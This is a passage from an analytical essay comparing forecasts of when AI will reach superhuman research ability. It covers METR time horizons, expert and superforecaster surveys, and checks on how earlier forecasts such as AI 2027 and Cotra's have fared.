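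They used several methods, with these results for the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent rate of progress in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in research uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
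| A simple model by Tom Davidson of AI improving its own software | Some time in 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

None of these methods extrapolates the trend in METR's time horizons. The forecasters who predict the earliest dates have largely stopped using the doubling time that made the subject popular, and now extrapolate how much AI speeds up research.

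The agreement between the methods is also weaker evidence than it looks. Most of them rely on recent figures from inside Anthropic, and the forecasters say METR's report influenced them most. They take it to mean that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, roughly METR's factor of two divided by the 1.2 that would remain without AI. If the true acceleration is nearer to 1.3, which METR said wouldn't surprise it, several of the dates lose their support together. Davidson also assumes that better software can keep the acceleration going without more chips. When the forecasters also required their model's runs to show only a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the February date moved later.

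"Research taste" in the table means judgment about which experiments are worth running, and it is the closest thing to planning in any of these methods. In the middle of the range of model runs behind the February date, AI already matched a median researcher's taste in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with METR's November results. Newsroom America reported that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Unreleased models may be better than the ones METR tested for that update. Still, a forecast that assumes AI already has good research judgment should come with an explanation of why the most direct public test of that judgment went so badly.

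Zvi broadly agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Without a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised but not shocked if nobody had come close by the end of 2028. He thinks some people are overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a real possibility. He also thinks much of the recent change comes from people catching up with evidence they should have taken seriously months earlier.

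Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on OpenAI's board, has gone further. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him, speaking for himself, as seeing "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of a government being overthrown. He was describing a chance of certain consequences, not a median date, and those consequences could come before or after any particular level of planning ability. The same article quotes Cotra as saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. "Naively" is an important qualifier, and she has also called for much more and better evidence. Mother Jones describes the six-month scenario as an outlier and reports that most people in the AI safety community still think such extreme risks are more likely a few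 years away than a few months.

An early-2026 post, *METR Time Horizons*, followed METR's chart more closely. It said the tenfold yearly growth of that period suggested a median of about three years to AGI, but it also predicted that growth would slow during 2026 or 2027. That puts the median around early 2029, toward the early end of the first table's range for a work-year.

Larger panels give much later dates, mostly for more demanding milestones. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, draws on the institute's regular surveys of AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with strong forecasting records. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that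 AGI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the community's dates in July 2026 were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system, a tougher milestone that also involves robotics.

The way a forecast defines its target can alone move the date by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models under human direction, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Their median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. Their median date for the full automation of labour was 69 years later, in 2116, partly because full automation also requires companies to adopt the machines. Rewording the same question moved the answers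 by 10 to 15 years. The report also finds that people with similar training, at the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions, so definitions don't explain all of the disagreement.

These milestones all differ from human-level planning. A superhuman AI researcher would almost certainly have to plan well, so the forecast date for one is roughly the latest date to expect human-level planning in AI research, though not necessarily in other fields. But an AI system could plan as well as a person and still miss the Forecasting Research Institute's milestone because it lacked some other skill in one occupation out of hundreds. A median forecast of 2050 for that milestone is therefore compatible with human-level planning decades earlier.

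Some critics reject reading dates off the chart at all. Witkin thinks METR's benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace large numbers of knowledge workers, regardless of the trend. Naam says forecasters have been "stunningly accurate" in many cases and did their best without data from real work, but he now wants them to start from the companies' internal success rates. Putting such rates into the formula, as with OpenAI's figures above, gives dates that are later but not all far off. If Witkin is right, though, no choice of starting point would help, because H₀ would measure the wrong thing. Malo and colleagues take a position between the critics and the forecasters. They extend METR's trend to ask which software products customers might soon be able to build for themselves, but call the result an extrapolation, not a forecast of what customers will do.

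### How past forecasts have done

Horizons have grown faster than the seven-month trend predicts. Starting from one hour in February 2025, the trend reaches eight hours in November 2026. If the best models are at about 40 hours, they are 2.3 doublings ahead of the trend, and horizons have doubled roughly every four months since February 2025. The size of the gap is uncertain because the comparison spans several versions of METR's tasks. But the task changes METR has measured so far are too small to explain a fivefold difference, since the largest shift it found in a recent model's estimated horizon was about 55%.

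Cotra's original forecast, made in January 2026, also now looks too low, but by a smaller margin of less than one doubling. Her median for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and her 80th percentile was about 40. The estimates of 30 to 40 hours for autumn 2026 fall between the two.

Her revised guess may turn out to be less accurate than the original. She raised her guess to more than 100 hours in early March because Claude Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks estimated to take people over eight hours, and had solved four of them reliably. Agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. Going from 40 hours to 100 would take 1.3 doublings in about a month. She warned that METR might struggle to build tasks hard enough to measure such horizons, and the available estimates are too rough to rule out her new figure. But her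 experience shows how easy it is to overcorrect after one surprising result. She also put the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026 at 10%. With a few weeks left there is no sign of that, which is the outcome she thought most likely.

AI 2027 forecast faster progress than occurred in its first year. In August 2025, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, posted GPT-5's horizons, including 25 minutes at 80% success. A reader replied that the superexponential line on AI 2027's graph reached four hours by the end of 2025, and that no model seemed likely to get there. The reader was right, since Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, both released that November, had 80% horizons of about half an hour. Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours the following spring, so the forecast that had looked implausible was only some months late, although the line had climbed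 further by then.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their own scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 with what happened and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%, but they thought that was a worse measure. At 65%, the scenario's rise from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of spanning 2027. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised the pace to about 75%, which by the same arithmetic gives roughly August 2027 to the end of 2028. Forecasters rarely publish such checks, and these two deserve credit for publishing an unflattering one. But they chose which predictions to include and how to combine them, so an outside group might have got a different percentage.

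By November, Lifland and colleagues were saying that AI's acceleration of research was five months ahead of the scenario. This and the 75% figure can both be true, because the 75% describes how far AI had progressed on a collection of measures by July, while the five months refers to how much AI was speeding up research in the autumn.

The newer model had the opposite problem from AI 2027. In August 2026 even its most aggressive version, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. If METR's estimate is right, that forecast was badly wrong within three months. In December 2025 the team had moved its dates later, mainly because it assumed smaller speed-ups before full automation of coding, and these were the speed-ups it then underestimated. The forecasters have listed possible reasons for the error but say they reached no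 strong conclusions. They got their February 2027 date from the same model by discarding the runs that didn't match METR's estimate.

The Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert on its panel is substantially underestimating near-term progress. This is only a weak reason to distrust the panel's 2050 forecast, because experts can be wrong about next year's benchmark scores and still be right about how long the last few occupations will take to automate.

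All of these checks cover less than two years and concern benchmarks, research speed or other intermediate steps. Sarma and colleagues complain that the field has almost no resolved forecasts that would show who is well calibrated. They suggest watching instead for concrete events, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own. They say this would require anyone expecting a long wait for AGI to revise their assumptions. On METR's scale, that event is one or two doublings away, if it hasn't already happened.
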